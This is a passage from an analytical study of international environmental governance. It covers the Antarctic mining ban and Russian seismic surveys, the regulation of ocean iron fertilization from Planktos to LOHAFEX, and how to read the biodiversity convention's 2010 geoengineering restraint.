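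If the amendment passed, all 26 would still have to ratify it. The other three current Consultative Parties, Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Ukraine, gained that status after 1991 and could not block it. The separate three-quarters requirement has no effect at present, because 26 is more than three quarters of 29. It would matter only if the number of Consultative Parties reached 35.

The government could use the withdrawal clause if ratification stalled. If the conference adopted the amendment in January 2050 and Australia refused to ratify it, the government could give notice in January 2053 and leave the Protocol in January 2055, six years after the process began. It would still be bound by the 1959 treaty, and other states would still have no duty to recognise its right to the minerals.

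If the conference rejected the amendment, the withdrawal clause would not apply, because it requires an adopted amendment. A government that lost the vote could not withdraw under Article 25, though it could still break the Protocol and accept the consequences. Opponents of mining would therefore do best to defeat the amendment at the conference. One refusal to ratify was enough to stop CRAMRA, but after 2048 one refusal to ratify an amendment would keep the ban in force only for the states that stayed in the Protocol.

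### Russia's surveys

The state-owned Russian company Rosgeo surveys the Antarctic seabed from the ship Akademik Alexander Karpinsky. Its crew fires airguns and records the echoes from layers of rock below. According to Daily Maverick's *Drunk Bond villain, no passport* (2026), a Rosgeo subsidiary has searched for oil and gas in Antarctic waters almost every year since the ban took effect in 1998. Six of its surveys since 2011 were in the Weddell Sea region, parts of which Argentina, Britain and Chile all claim.

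Rosgeo has often described the work in commercial terms. In February 2020 it announced that it had surveyed 4,400 kilometres of lines in the Riiser-Larsen Sea, off East Antarctica, to assess the area's oil and gas potential (S&P Global, 2020). Rosgeo also put the potential resources at 70 billion tonnes, or roughly 510 billion barrels.

That figure caused alarm four years later, while a House of Commons committee was examining whether Russia might be breaking the ban. Klaus Dodds, a professor of geopolitics, told the committee that the surveys could amount to prospecting. In May 2024 some British newspapers reported that Russia had discovered 510 billion barrels in waters that Britain claims. The Wilson Center's *Antarctic Diplomacy in a BRICS+ World*, a commentary that Dodds co-wrote, traced the number to the 2020 document and noted that much of the ship's work had been off East Antarctica,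 outside the British claim. The number was an estimate of what the rocks might contain, and nobody had drilled a well to test it.

Russia maintained that the voyages were scientific, S&P Global reported at the time. Rosgeo had already told Daily Maverick (2023) that the surveys were purely scientific and would be of no practical use after 2048. This is hard to accept because the records of Rosgeo's subsidiary include minutes of a 2019 meeting in St Petersburg that give that season's objective as assessing the "mineral resource potential" of Antarctica and its seas.

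A criminal case added to the doubts in October 2025. Russian authorities had arrested Leonid Pshenichnov, a Ukrainian marine biologist who worked on proposals for protected areas at sea. Walters, in *US Senate chair*, describes an alleged copy of the charge sheet, according to which those proposals would deprive Russia of the chance to exploit hydrocarbons on Antarctica's continental shelf. The head of Ukraine's delegation confirmed that the original charges mentioned Russia's interest in the hydrocarbons, and said that prosecutors had since changed them. If the original charges did mention it, at least one part of the Russian state thinks Russia may want to extract the oil.

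### Research or prospecting

The State Department's handbook acknowledges that some geological research uses methods "virtually indistinguishable" from those of prospectors. A geologist can use a seismic profile to study how the continents broke apart, and an oil company can use the same profile to find sediment thick enough to hold oil. The difference, according to the handbook, is that scientists have to announce their expeditions in advance and make their results freely available.

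The Protocol does not define scientific research, and CRAMRA, which never took effect, defined prospecting by its aim. Alan Hemmings, a specialist in Antarctic law who observed the 1991 negotiations, applies CRAMRA's definition. He told Walters that the Russians are violating the Protocol by prospecting but do not appear to be exploring, because there is no sign of exploratory drilling. His reading of Article 7 is reasonable, but CRAMRA's definitions do not bind Russia. An arbitrator would have to infer the purpose of a voyage from documents, funding and what happened to the data.

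The evidence on Russia's openness is mixed. Russian geologists have published research based on Antarctic seismic surveys and contributed data to an international library. In January 2023, environmental groups demonstrated against the Karpinsky in Cape Town, as gCaptain's *Russian Antarctic vessel docks in South Africa as green groups protest* (2023) reported. But after that season, the subsidiary's website stopped reporting the ship's movements.

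The ship's tracking signal has also been unreliable. In February 2023 the signal suggested that the ship was heading for Estonia when it was sailing to Antarctica. In December 2025 the Estonian Navy told Daily Maverick that, according to its surveillance data, the ship had not left Russian waters since May 2024. But a Russian paper for the Antarctic Treaty meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026 lists seismic work by the ship during the 2024–25 season, between the Amundsen and Ross seas and in the Bellingshausen Sea.

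Daily Maverick concludes that the ship faked its position. This is the most likely explanation, since Russia had little reason to invent a controversial survey. The motive is less clear. The first false signal came just after the Cape Town protests, and the United States has had the ship under sanctions since February 2024, so its operators had reasons unrelated to Article 7 to hide its location. Russia also eventually reported the survey, though long after other governments could have observed it.

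The ban discourages states from being open about prospecting. Under CRAMRA, Russia could have prospected legally, but it would have had to declare nine months ahead which minerals it was looking for. Such a declaration would now be an admission that it was breaking the Protocol.

### How other governments responded

Governments have mostly avoided confronting Russia at the treaty meetings. In 2011 Russia presented an Antarctic strategy that listed investigating minerals and hydrocarbons among its top three objectives, and *Le Monde* remarked that no official protest had followed. In 2023 the United States led an effort to reaffirm the mining ban at the meeting in Helsinki. Russia joined the consensus, which required no change in its stated position because it says it already complies with the ban.

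The United States took stronger action outside the treaty system. In February 2024 it imposed energy sanctions on the Karpinsky, according to Daily Maverick's *Antarctic diplomatic spat spurs renewed push for unambiguous mining ban* (2024). In February 2026 Jim Risch, who chairs the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, publicly accused Russia of commercial exploration in violation of the Antarctic Treaty. Hemmings thought Risch had named the wrong offence and the wrong agreement.

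Britain has moved from reassurance to opposition. Walters (2025) reported in *Westminster moves to counter Russian ‘mining’ in Antarctica after Daily Maverick probe* that the government would respond to Parliament's concerns by including action against mining in its first Antarctic strategy. The strategy, published that December, describes prospecting as illegal. By contrast, South Africa, whose port the ship has often used, held after the 2023 protests that the treaty's freedom of scientific investigation covered the surveys, according to Daily Maverick (2025).

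No state submitted a paper about the surveys to the Hiroshima meeting. Article 13 of the Protocol obliges each Party to alert the others to any activity it thinks affects the Protocol's objectives, so Britain's silence seems inconsistent with its own strategy. According to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the meeting adopted a resolution urging governments to use the treaty's electronic information-sharing system more. This could help with late or missing notices, but only if governments report honestly.

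No government has taken Russia to arbitration over its Antarctic surveys. One likely reason is that a Russian victory would establish, for every other country, that such surveys are lawful. A formal complaint at the annual meeting would also achieve little, because Russia could block any decision against it. Inspections are not a substitute, because inspectors have a right to board a ship only when it is loading or unloading in Antarctica, and a survey ship can work offshore for a whole season without doing either.

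### Would anyone have mined?

The ban may have held mainly because mining in Antarctica would lose money. Ice averaging about two kilometres thick covers nearly all the land. Offshore, icebergs can scrape the seabed where a company would lay its pipes, and sea ice shuts ships out of many areas for much of the year. Russia can legally drill in the Arctic, much closer to its ports and customers, but by the early 2020s only one oil platform was producing on its Arctic shelf. S&P Global, reporting on the 2020 survey, thought that even an open search for Antarctic oil might not start a rush.

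The timing of the ban supports this explanation. Oil prices rose steeply in the 1970s, when governments first worried about Antarctic minerals, and collapsed in 1986. Australia and France refused CRAMRA in 1989, when no one was ready to build a mine in Antarctica.

Governments nevertheless acted as if the minerals might matter one day. They spent six years negotiating who would approve mines, the United States insisted on a way to leave the ban, and Russia has paid for surveys for decades. These were fairly small commitments to keep mining possible in the distant future, so they are weak evidence that any government would have started mining without the ban.

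Russia's restraint is also hard to interpret. It has surveyed the seabed but has apparently never drilled it for oil. A well would cost far more than a survey and be much harder to pass off as research. Either the expense or the ban could explain why Russia stopped at surveys, so its behaviour does not show which mattered more.

The ban probably does most to deter steps short of mining, such as a test well that a government might fund out of curiosity or to strengthen its position. It is not known whether the ban could withstand a profitable discovery. Even then, as in 1970, no government could sell a company a lease that all the others would recognise.

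## Ocean fertilization and the first attempts to stop it, 2007 to 2009

Governments banned mining in Antarctica before anyone had opened a mine there, but scientists had already fertilized patches of ocean in eleven experiments between 1993 and 2004, before any treaty meeting tried to restrict the practice. In 2007 a Californian company planned a much larger fertilization project for profit, and governments had to work out whether a treaty about dumping waste applied to it.

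### How iron might store carbon

Surface water in the Southern Ocean, the subarctic Pacific and the eastern equatorial Pacific contains plenty of nitrate and phosphate but few phytoplankton, the microscopic algae at the base of the marine food web. In the late 1980s the oceanographer John Martin argued that the algae lacked iron. "Give me half a tanker of iron, and I'll give you an ice age," he joked in 1988. Ice cores showed that more iron-rich dust had fallen during the last ice age, when the air held less carbon dioxide, so Martin thought iron might have helped to cool the planet.

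In a typical experiment, a ship sails back and forth releasing dissolved iron sulphate. The algae multiply over the next days and weeks, taking up carbon dioxide from the water, which then absorbs more from the air. Dead algae clump together and sink, along with the droppings of the animals that ate them. Bacteria in the deep ocean turn this material back into carbon dioxide, but the deep water may not return to the surface for decades or centuries.

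Most of the carbon in a bloom never reaches the deep ocean. Animals and bacteria usually consume the bloom near the surface and release its carbon as carbon dioxide, which can soon return to the air. In 2002 researchers followed a bloom in the Gulf of Alaska until it died, and only 8% of the carbon it had taken up sank below 120 metres (Strong, Cullen and Chisholm, 2009). Their review, *Ocean Fertilization*, is the fullest account of the early experiments, but it also argues for abandoning fertilization as a climate policy.

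Even carbon that sinks may not stay in the deep ocean. When deep water rises again, it brings the carbon back to the surface, together with nitrate and phosphate. Algae can recapture that carbon only if they have enough iron, so someone would have to keep fertilizing the same seas indefinitely.

Martin's early estimates were far too high. Freestone and Rayfuse (2008), in *Ocean iron fertilization and international law*, cite his suggestion that 430,000 tons of iron in the Southern Ocean could remove three billion tons of carbon a year, or about 7,000 tons for each ton of iron. Experiments in the Southern Ocean drew down an average of about 4,300 atoms of carbon for each atom of iron. If a fifth of this carbon reached the deep ocean, as the scientists who reviewed the results assumed, each ton of iron would store about 190 tons of carbon, almost 40 times less than Martin had suggested.

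The results varied widely, however. In a 2004 experiment in the Southern Ocean, known as EIFEX, more than half of the bloom's carbon sank below 1,000 metres, according to The Conversation's *Mixing iron into the north Pacific stirs geo-engineering controversy*. Fertilization can therefore work in the right place, but its potential is limited. Strong and colleagues cite a 2008 model in which algae everywhere had all the iron they could use. In the model, the oceans stored extra carbon equal to about 11% of the world's 2004 emissions, but could keep up that rate for only a year or two.

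Fertilization on that scale could do serious harm. A huge bloom would use up nitrate and phosphate that currents would otherwise carry to fisheries elsewhere. As the bloom decayed, it would consume oxygen in deeper water and could increase production of methane and nitrous oxide, both powerful greenhouse gases. Some algae that thrive on iron also make a nerve poison that builds up in the food chain and can sicken marine mammals and people.

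According to The Conversation, by 2012 no experiment had produced any of the feared effects, with the possible exception of nutrient depletion. This is slightly too reassuring, because in 2010 biologists reported finding the nerve poison domoic acid in stored samples from two of the experiments, although nobody had seen it harm animals. The experiments were also too small and short to reveal the worst effects, such as oxygen loss or poorer fishing, which might appear years later and far away. Strong and colleagues warn that natural variation could hide the damage until it was irreversible.

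### Planktos looks for a ship and a flag

Russ George, the entrepreneur behind Planktos, had already tried fertilization in 2002, when he scattered iron-based paint pigment east of Hawaii from a yacht belonging to the musician Neil Young. George called it "more of a business experiment" and never published the results.

In early 2007 Planktos announced a far bigger release, of up to 100 tonnes of iron over 10,000 square kilometres of international waters west of the Galápagos Islands. The largest patch scientists had fertilized by then measured 225 square kilometres. Planktos planned to make six such voyages by 2009 and sell the stored carbon as credits to people and companies wanting to offset their emissions. It had already donated credits to two Californian environmental groups in late 2006, before releasing any of the iron meant to generate them.

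Planktos's business looks weak in hindsight. At the average rate from the Southern Ocean experiments, 100 tonnes of iron would have stored the equivalent of about 70,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $10 a tonne, the credits would have brought in roughly $700,000, which would have had to cover the ship, crew, iron and months of monitoring.

Planktos had bought a retired American research ship, the Weatherbird II, and in May 2007 the EPA warned that using it might require a permit under American ocean dumping law. According to a National Post report copied in *And Where is the Weatherbird II?* (2007), George answered that the iron would be far too dilute to need a permit, and that he would use a ship with a flag of convenience if the EPA stood in his way. Countries that offer such flags register foreign-owned ships and often regulate them lightly. American dumping law covers American ships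 and any ship that loads its cargo in the United States, so it would not have covered a foreign ship that loaded its iron elsewhere.

In June the EPA told the London treaties' scientific advisers that it would not allow the release from an American-flagged ship. Planktos apparently assured the agency that it would use a foreign-flagged ship. Ecuadorian officials responsible for the Galápagos told the company that its plan threatened the islands, a World Heritage Site, but they had no authority over international waters. The Canada-based ETC Group urged the EPA to intervene, and the Sea Shepherd Society threatened to block the ship at sea.

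Late in 2007 the Weatherbird II crossed the Atlantic instead. An employee quoted in *Greenpeace Wins! Planktos Global Warming Research Blocked* (2007) said Planktos had moved its first test because of Ecuador's concerns and hoped to work with scientists in the Canary Islands. Spain refused to let the ship into port there. The employee blamed environmentalists for lobbying the Spanish government and said the ship was carrying no iron. The ship docked in Madeira, Portugal, and waited for money.

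On 13 February 2008 Planktos postponed its plans indefinitely. The company said that "a highly effective disinformation campaign waged by anti-offset crusaders" had made it difficult to raise capital (Planktos 2008).

No regulator had forbidden Planktos to spread iron on the high seas. The EPA pushed it towards sailing under a foreign flag, Ecuador's objections led it to change the site, and Spain closed one port. These obstacles delayed the company and cost it money, but it could still have chartered another ship and sailed from somewhere else. The London Parties had by then advised against large releases, but *Planktos dead in the water* (Courtland, 2008) pointed out that their statement could not legally stop a company.

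Planktos failed because investors stopped funding it. Campaigners probably contributed by making the company notorious, though Planktos had an obvious reason to blame them for its failure. Oceanographers told Courtland that Planktos had few links with scientists and could not have produced credible research. The company could also sell only to people buying carbon credits voluntarily. Freestone and Rayfuse explain that the official credit scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of the time, accepted no natural carbon stores except newly planted forests, and the European Union's carbon market accepted none.

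Less than a month after Planktos gave up, its rival Climos announced that it had raised $3.5 million. Climos had hired Margaret Leinen, an oceanographer and former senior official of the US National Science Foundation, and promised to carry out an environmental assessment and seek permits before releasing any iron. Some investors were therefore still willing, after the London statement, to back an ocean fertilization company that took regulators seriously.

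### Placement or dumping

Greenpeace had told the London treaties' scientific advisers about ocean fertilization in 1999, according to IMO's *Ocean Fertilization under the LC/LP*. But the Parties could not even agree that year on whether carbon dioxide from power stations was industrial waste, and they left the subject to their scientists. A plan by the company Planktos made the subject urgent, and the United States, Greenpeace and the conservation body IUCN submitted papers on the plan to the scientists' meeting in Spain in June 2007.

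Both London treaties define dumping as the deliberate disposal of "wastes or other matter" at sea, but exclude the "placement of matter for a purpose other than the mere disposal thereof". Someone who sinks concrete blocks to build an artificial reef, for example, is placing them rather than dumping them. Planktos could argue the same about its iron, since it wanted the algae to use it. But the exclusion applies only if the placement is not contrary to the aims of the treaties, which include protecting the sea from pollution.

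Freestone and Rayfuse offered two reasons to treat fertilization as dumping anyway. One was that a company storing carbon in the sea is indirectly disposing of carbon dioxide from the air. This argument is ingenious but strained, because the ship never carries the carbon dioxide, and the argument would not cover someone who fertilized the sea only to feed fish.

Freestone and Rayfuse's better argument was that fertilization may harm marine life and so conflicts with the treaties' aims, whatever its purpose. But it is hard to decide how much risk is too much. They thought that those who wanted to fertilize the sea should have to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. A company could have replied that a dozen years of experiments had shown almost no harm. The treaties did not set a burden of proof for iron fertilization.

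The Parties could largely settle the matter by agreeing on how to interpret their treaties, but a determined company could still avoid those treaties by registering itself and its ship in a state that had not joined them and loading the iron there.

### From caution to a de facto moratorium

The scientific groups of the London treaties took the first step in June 2007 by issuing a "statement of concern". They warned that too little was known about iron fertilization to justify large-scale operations, which might harm the marine environment and human health. In November the Parties endorsed the statement and agreed that the treaties covered ocean fertilization. They urged governments to use "the utmost caution" and said large-scale operations were "currently not justified". They also recognised that each state could consider proposals case by case.

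The Parties did not define "large-scale". In 2008 the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission, UNESCO's ocean science body, proposed that it mean anything bigger than 200 by 200 kilometres. The Planktos release, which had caused the alarm, would not have counted as large-scale under that definition.

The Parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity went further at their conference in Bonn in May 2008. In part of decision IX/16, *Biodiversity and climate change*, they asked governments "to ensure that ocean fertilization activities do not take place" until there was an adequate scientific basis for fertilization, including an assessment of its risks, and a "global, transparent and effective" system to control it. The decision exempts only "small scale scientific research studies within coastal waters". Even these must be justified by a need for specific data, undergo a thorough prior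 assessment, remain under strict control and generate no carbon credits or other commercial gain.

The wording is a request to Parties and an appeal to other governments, so it is not legally binding, but many people called it a moratorium. According to ETC Group (2024), the Parties reaffirmed it by consensus at their sixteenth conference.

Oceanographers objected to the exception for coastal waters. Rivers and sediments usually supply plenty of iron near land, so adding more there would reveal little about the iron-poor open ocean, where scientists had done their experiments. *Ocean Fertilization policy on stage at the United Nations*, a message from 2008, reports that an expert group set up by the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission criticised the restriction almost immediately. Strong and colleagues report that many people regarded the coastal clause as an aberration. Even so, read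 literally, it allowed only research that was of little use for answering the scientific question that the Parties had made a condition of lifting the moratorium.

The London Parties avoided this problem in resolution LC-LP.1, adopted on 31 October 2008 after what IMO describes as intensive debate. *A Brief Primer on Ocean Fertilization* (Currie, 2012) reproduces the main terms. The Parties agreed that ocean fertilization "other than legitimate scientific research should not be allowed". They would regard any other fertilization as contrary to the aims of the treaties, so it could not count as placement. They adopted the stronger of the two legal arguments without deciding whether iron was waste.

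| | London Parties, November 2007 | Biodiversity decision IX/16, May 2008 | London resolution LC-LP.1, October 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they opposed | Large-scale operations | All fertilization, until science and controls are adequate | All fertilization except legitimate research |
| Research they accepted | Left to each state, with caution | Small studies in coastal waters | Legitimate research in any waters, assessed case by case |
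| Sale of carbon credits | No specific rule | Forbidden for the exempted studies | Left open for research |
| Legal force | Advice | Non-binding request | Non-binding, but an agreed reading of binding treaties |

In 2009 the London treaties' Intersessional Technical Working Group on Ocean Fertilization described resolution LC-LP.1 as non-binding. The resolution still had more legal weight than an ordinary appeal to governments, because the treaties it interpreted were binding. A government that accepted the Parties' interpretation would have to treat commercial fertilization as dumping under its own law, and could refuse a permit or prosecute.

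The Parties had not yet agreed on what counted as "legitimate" research, which probably helped the resolution pass. Governments that wanted a ban and those that wanted to protect science could both accept the term. The Parties did not adopt a framework for assessing research until 2010. In the meantime, they asked governments to use the best guidance available.

### Two ministries and one ship

In January 2009 the German icebreaker Polarstern was heading from South Africa into the South Atlantic with 48 scientists, many of them Indian, and 20 tonnes of iron sulphate. Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute ran the expedition, called LOHAFEX from the Hindi word for iron, with India's National Institute of Oceanography. The institutes planned to fertilize about 300 square kilometres of the Scotia Sea, according to *Ocean fertilization experiment suspended* (Schiermeier, 2009).

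ETC Group accused the expedition of defying the moratorium. The German government was evidently divided over the experiment. Its Environment Ministry objected, fearing damage to the country's credibility as a leader in protecting biodiversity, according to DW's *German Ministries responding!!* (2009). Germany had hosted the Bonn conference only eight months earlier. But Victor Smetacek, the expedition's co-chief scientist, wrote from the ship that he had the "explicit permission" of the German and Indian governments, according to ETC Group (2009).

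The Research Ministry, which provided much of the institute's funding, then suspended the experiment while the ship was on its way and asked for an independent assessment. About two weeks later, on 26 January, the institute announced in *Polarstern expedition “LOHAFEX” can be conducted* (2009) that the experiment could go ahead. The two ministries had commissioned reviews, which concluded that the experiment broke neither environmental standards nor international law.

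The next day, the crew began releasing 10 tonnes of iron sulphate, which contained about two tonnes of iron. Members of the team later reported fertilizing the patch a second time with a similar amount. A bloom grew as expected over the 300 square kilometres, but small crustaceans ate much of it, and almost none of the extra carbon sank into the deep ocean. The water contained too little dissolved silica for a large bloom of diatoms, the glassy-shelled algae that had carried so much carbon down in EIFEX. The Indian institute said the results had "dampened the hopes" of using iron in the Southern Ocean to slow climate change.

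LOHAFEX met most of the conditions in decision IX/16. It was scientific, sold no carbon credits and was small by the oceanographic commission's proposed standard, although it was the largest such experiment up to then. The institute had prepared a risk assessment. But the patch was in the open ocean, and the exception covered only coastal waters. According to Strong and colleagues, the scientists argued that the iron would stimulate "coastal species" of algae, and the Research Ministry apparently accepted this. The argument is not convincing, because the decision specifies where a study may take place and does not mention species.

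LOHAFEX therefore went against the Bonn biodiversity decision. The reviewers were still right that it broke no law, because the decision was only a request. The experiment also complied with the London resolution, which allowed legitimate research in any waters. Germany was a Party to all three treaties, so its Environment Ministry could cite the Bonn decision while its Research Ministry relied on the London resolution.

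Neither the Bonn decision nor the earlier London statement was binding, but the decision had a more direct effect on LOHAFEX than the statement had on Planktos. Germany funded the institute and controlled the ship, so it could halt the experiment with one instruction and could also let it resume, on a doubtful reading of the decision, without asking any other government.

The London Parties hoped to prevent another such dispute. At their November 2009 meeting, they kept open all eight options before them, which ranged from a new statement of concern to a separate article in the Protocol.

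## The biodiversity convention's geoengineering decision, 2010 to 2026

The Bonn conference of 2008 had asked governments to halt only one kind of geoengineering, ocean fertilization. In May 2010 the biodiversity convention's scientific advisers met in Nairobi and discussed extending the request to all kinds, including methods that would reflect sunlight. They sent a draft to the tenth Conference of the Parties (COP10) in Nagoya, Japan. According to ETC Group's *The Geoengineering Moratorium under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity* (2010), geoengineering was on the agenda there under three items, and no government spoke against the existing restraint on ocean fertilization. On 29 October the conference adopted decision X/33, on biodiversity and climate change. Its paragraph 8(w), a single sentence, is what people usually mean by the UN moratorium on geoengineering.

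### Paragraph 8(w), clause by clause

The sentence is about 140 words long. In summary, the Parties invited governments to consider ensuring that no geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until the science is adequate, except for small, controlled studies.

Paragraph 8(w) is one item in a long list of advice, so its force depends partly on the list's introduction. That introduction, reproduced in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, says that the conference "invites" Parties and other governments, "according to national circumstances and priorities", to "consider the guidance below". A government could consider the guidance, decide not to follow it because it had other priorities, and still have done what the conference invited it to do.

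The item itself begins with a much stronger verb, "ensure". To ensure that something does not happen, a government has to control companies and universities as well as its own agencies. The Bonn decision used the same verb, but introduced it with a direct request. The Nagoya decision covers many more activities than the Bonn one, but in weaker language.

The restraint applies to activities that "may affect biodiversity". This threshold is low, because nobody has to show that harm is likely, but it still excludes tests too small to affect any living thing.

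Two conditions determine how long the restraint lasts. It applies "in the absence of" global, transparent and effective control of geoengineering, and "until" there is an adequate scientific basis and governments have properly considered the risks, including social, economic and cultural ones. The Bonn decision had joined its conditions with "and", so fertilization had to wait for both the science and the controls. The Nagoya decision links its conditions more loosely. If scientists understood the effects of stratospheric particles well by 2040, but states had created no body to control their use, a government could argue that the "until" condition no longer applied. If states created the controls before the science was ready, a government could argue that the whole restraint had lapsed.

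ETC Group lists the conditions as if geoengineers had to meet them all. This reading has some support in the text, because paragraph 8(w) also requires governments to act "in line and consistent with" the Bonn decision. Most negotiators probably intended it, but the grammar allows the more permissive reading.

The paragraph also does not specify who judges whether the science is adequate. If each government judges for itself, the unilateralist's curse applies again, and the most optimistic government can go ahead much as if the Parties had adopted nothing.

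The exception covers "small scale scientific research studies" in a "controlled setting". Researchers must need specific data and must first thoroughly assess the possible effects on the environment. The study must also respect Article 3 of the convention, under which states may exploit their own resources but must not damage the environment beyond their borders. Oceanographers had objected to Bonn's exception for coastal waters, and "controlled setting" avoids that problem, but the Parties did not define the term. A laboratory clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether a constantly monitored patch of open sea does. ETC Group concluded that computer modelling would pass and that "virtually no open field trials" could.

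Paragraph 8(w) omits the Bonn decision's ban on selling carbon credits from exempted studies. This makes little difference for ocean fertilization, because governments are to keep following the Bonn decision under paragraph 8(x). For other methods, a company could sell credits to pay for a small trial and still claim that the trial was research.

### The footnote

A footnote provisionally defines geoengineering as technologies that deliberately reduce the sunlight reaching the Earth, or increase the storage of carbon from the atmosphere, "on a large scale that may affect biodiversity". It excludes capturing carbon dioxide at a fossil-fuel plant before it escapes. At Bolivia's request, the conference recorded that this exclusion was not an endorsement of the technology. Cloud seeding to bring rain is also outside the definition because it is not meant to reduce sunlight or store carbon.

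If the words "on a large scale" make geoengineering large by definition, a small experiment is not geoengineering, and the exception for small studies has nothing to exempt. A broader reading is that the phrase describes what a technology could do at full size, so even a small test of it counts. On that reading, releasing a kilogram of chalk dust from a balloon 20 kilometres up to see how the particles spread would be a test of geoengineering and would need the exception. On the narrow reading, the test would fall outside the paragraph, as it would on either reading if a kilogram of dust could not affect biodiversity.

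The Parties described the definition as provisional. In 2012, in decision XI/20, they listed it with three others and did not choose among them. One of those three covers only methods that change the Earth's energy balance, so it would include reflecting sunlight but not fertilizing the ocean.

### Why the Parties cannot vote

Article 23 of the convention requires the Parties to adopt their rules of procedure by consensus. A draft rule would let a two-thirds majority decide matters of substance if every effort at consensus failed. Since the first conference in 1994, that rule has stayed in square brackets, which mark text not yet agreed. The main disagreement was over money, because wealthy countries would be heavily outnumbered in any vote on what they should pay. The Parties do vote on some lesser matters. In October 2026 they voted for Quito to host their next conference, according to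 Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026).

The chair has some latitude in deciding whether a consensus exists. In 2002 the chair declared a decision on invasive species adopted although Australia had formally objected, and Australia later disputed the decision's validity. In 2022 the Chinese president of COP15 declared the convention's main plan for the decade adopted just after the delegate of the Democratic Republic of the Congo refused to support it. A UN lawyer advised that the delegate had made a comment, not a formal objection.

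Chairs usually avoid such scenes by cutting any passage that someone opposes. *CBD-COP17* (2026), an analysis by the German political foundation Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, describes how this worked at the Yerevan conference in October 2026. The Armenian presidency consulted ministers behind closed doors and offered compromise texts that left out the disputed passages, including one on transforming the economic and financial system. When nobody objected, the president declared the texts adopted.

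The Nagoya sentence seems to have come from a similar process. Governments that wanted a ban could point to "ensure" and "no". Those that wanted to protect their scientists could cite the exception, and those that disliked instructions from abroad could cite "invites" and "national circumstances". Some of the ambiguity may be accidental. ETC Group describes delegates working late at night, most of them in a foreign language, and fitting as many subordinate clauses as they could into one sentence.

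Article 29 allows the Parties to amend the convention itself without consensus, by a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The Parties have not used this route for geoengineering.

### Sterile seeds and gene drives

The same conference had adopted a similar restraint in 2000, on plants engineered to produce sterile seeds. Farmers growing these "Terminator" crops could not save seed to plant the next year. The Parties recommended that governments approve no field tests until scientific data could justify them, and no commercial use until strictly controlled assessments had shown the seeds to be safe and beneficial. In 2005 and 2006 several governments, including Canada and New Zealand, tried to loosen this by letting each country assess the seeds case by case. The Parties rejected the change at their 2006 conference in Curitiba, Brazil. No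 company has sold such seeds, but the decision probably had only a small part in this, because the seed company Monsanto had already promised in 1999, after a public outcry, not to commercialise them.

Campaigners failed to get a moratorium on gene drives in 2018. A gene drive is an engineered genetic change that passes to nearly all of an organism's offspring instead of about half, so it can spread through a wild population. A draft for the conference in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, included bracketed text calling on governments to refrain from releasing such organisms. But several African governments wanted to keep the option of using gene-drive mosquitoes against malaria. The Parties settled on the case-by-case approach they had rejected for sterile seeds. Their decision 14/19 calls on governments to consider a release only after a scientifically sound risk assessment and with measures in place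 to manage the risks.

ETC Group mentions two more proposed moratoria, on genetically modified trees and fish, that most governments supported but that never reached consensus. The pattern fits the model of ten governments, in which a halt by consensus passes when no participating government has a project it wants to protect. In 2010 no Party had a programme to deploy geoengineering. If one had already invested heavily in the technology, the outcome would probably have been closer to the gene-drive decision.

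### The United States outside the room

When the Nagoya conference met, ETC Group counted three states that had not ratified the convention: Andorra, the Holy See and the United States. Andorra has since joined it, so the United States is now the only UN member outside the convention.

American delegates attend the conferences as observers, so they can speak and lobby but cannot block a decision. The Parties therefore reached consensus in 2010 without needing the consent of one of the governments most able to deploy solar geoengineering, which made the agreement easier to reach but less valuable. Paragraph 8(w) addresses "other Governments" as well as Parties, but the United States has accepted none of the convention's duties, such as the duty in Article 14 to assess projects that could seriously harm biodiversity.

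ETC Group argued in 2010 that the American government typically follows the convention's decisions, having signed the treaty and declared that it meant to ratify. That reasonably described past practice, but the practice offers little protection. The Senate has still not consented to ratification more than thirty years after the signing, and a president who ignored paragraph 8(w) would not be breaking a promise.

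The United States does have a say in other forums, including the UN Environment Assembly. In March 2019 Switzerland proposed that the assembly commission an assessment of geoengineering and how to govern it. The United States and Saudi Arabia opposed the proposal, and Switzerland withdrew it. A second Swiss proposal failed in 2024, this time partly because African and Pacific governments wanted a firmer commitment against using solar geoengineering. These failures have helped keep the restraint in place, because paragraph 8(w) applies while there are no global controls.

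### Moratorium, plea or guardrail

ETC Group calls paragraph 8(w) a de facto moratorium and also refers to it as "the prohibition". It argues that governments that join a consensus try hard not to violate it, because doing so would risk their credibility. Andrew Light, a former senior climate official at the US State Department, called a later version of the text a "plea", not a ban, according to Geoengineering Monitor's *UN to extend freeze on geoengineering* (2016).

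The two sides disagree less than these words suggest. ETC Group concedes that the word "moratorium" does not appear in the text, that the conference cannot enforce the decision, and that the United States has no obligation to honour it. But it overstates the decision when it describes the Parties as "unanimously urging themselves" to prohibit geoengineering, because in 2010 they invited themselves only to consider guidance. The text therefore supports Light's view of the decision's legal force.

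However, "plea" is too weak a word for paragraph 8(w), which names a class of activities, specifies that none of them should take place, and sets conditions for lifting the restraint. A legislature could copy most of this text into a statute banning geoengineering.

Germany's federal environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, takes a position between these two. Its 2019 paper *Das De Facto-Moratorium für Geoengineering unter der Biodiversitätskonvention* accepts that the decision is not a binding treaty but calls it an important guardrail for governments. The paper also treats the smallest experiments as usually outside the decision, because they cannot affect biodiversity. This reading is hard to reconcile with ETC Group's view that almost every outdoor trial is off limits, and it follows the decision's wording more closely.

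The German agency twice claims more than the decision's text supports. It refers to a "duty" on states to control even small trials, including privately funded ones. Such control is sensible policy, but a non-binding invitation cannot create a duty. The agency also reads the decision as a mandate to develop a global system of control. But the Parties asked the secretariat to study gaps in existing rules, mentioned only a "possible need" for global control, and added that the biodiversity convention might not be the best place for it.

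A non-binding decision can still affect how a court interprets a treaty. In a 2014 ruling on Japan's whaling near Antarctica, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the whaling commission's non-binding recommendations could help to interpret the whaling treaty if the members had adopted them by consensus. A court might use paragraph 8(w) in the same way, for example to decide what Article 14 requires of a Party planning to cool the planet. Article 14 is binding, although each Party has to comply only "as far as possible and as appropriate".

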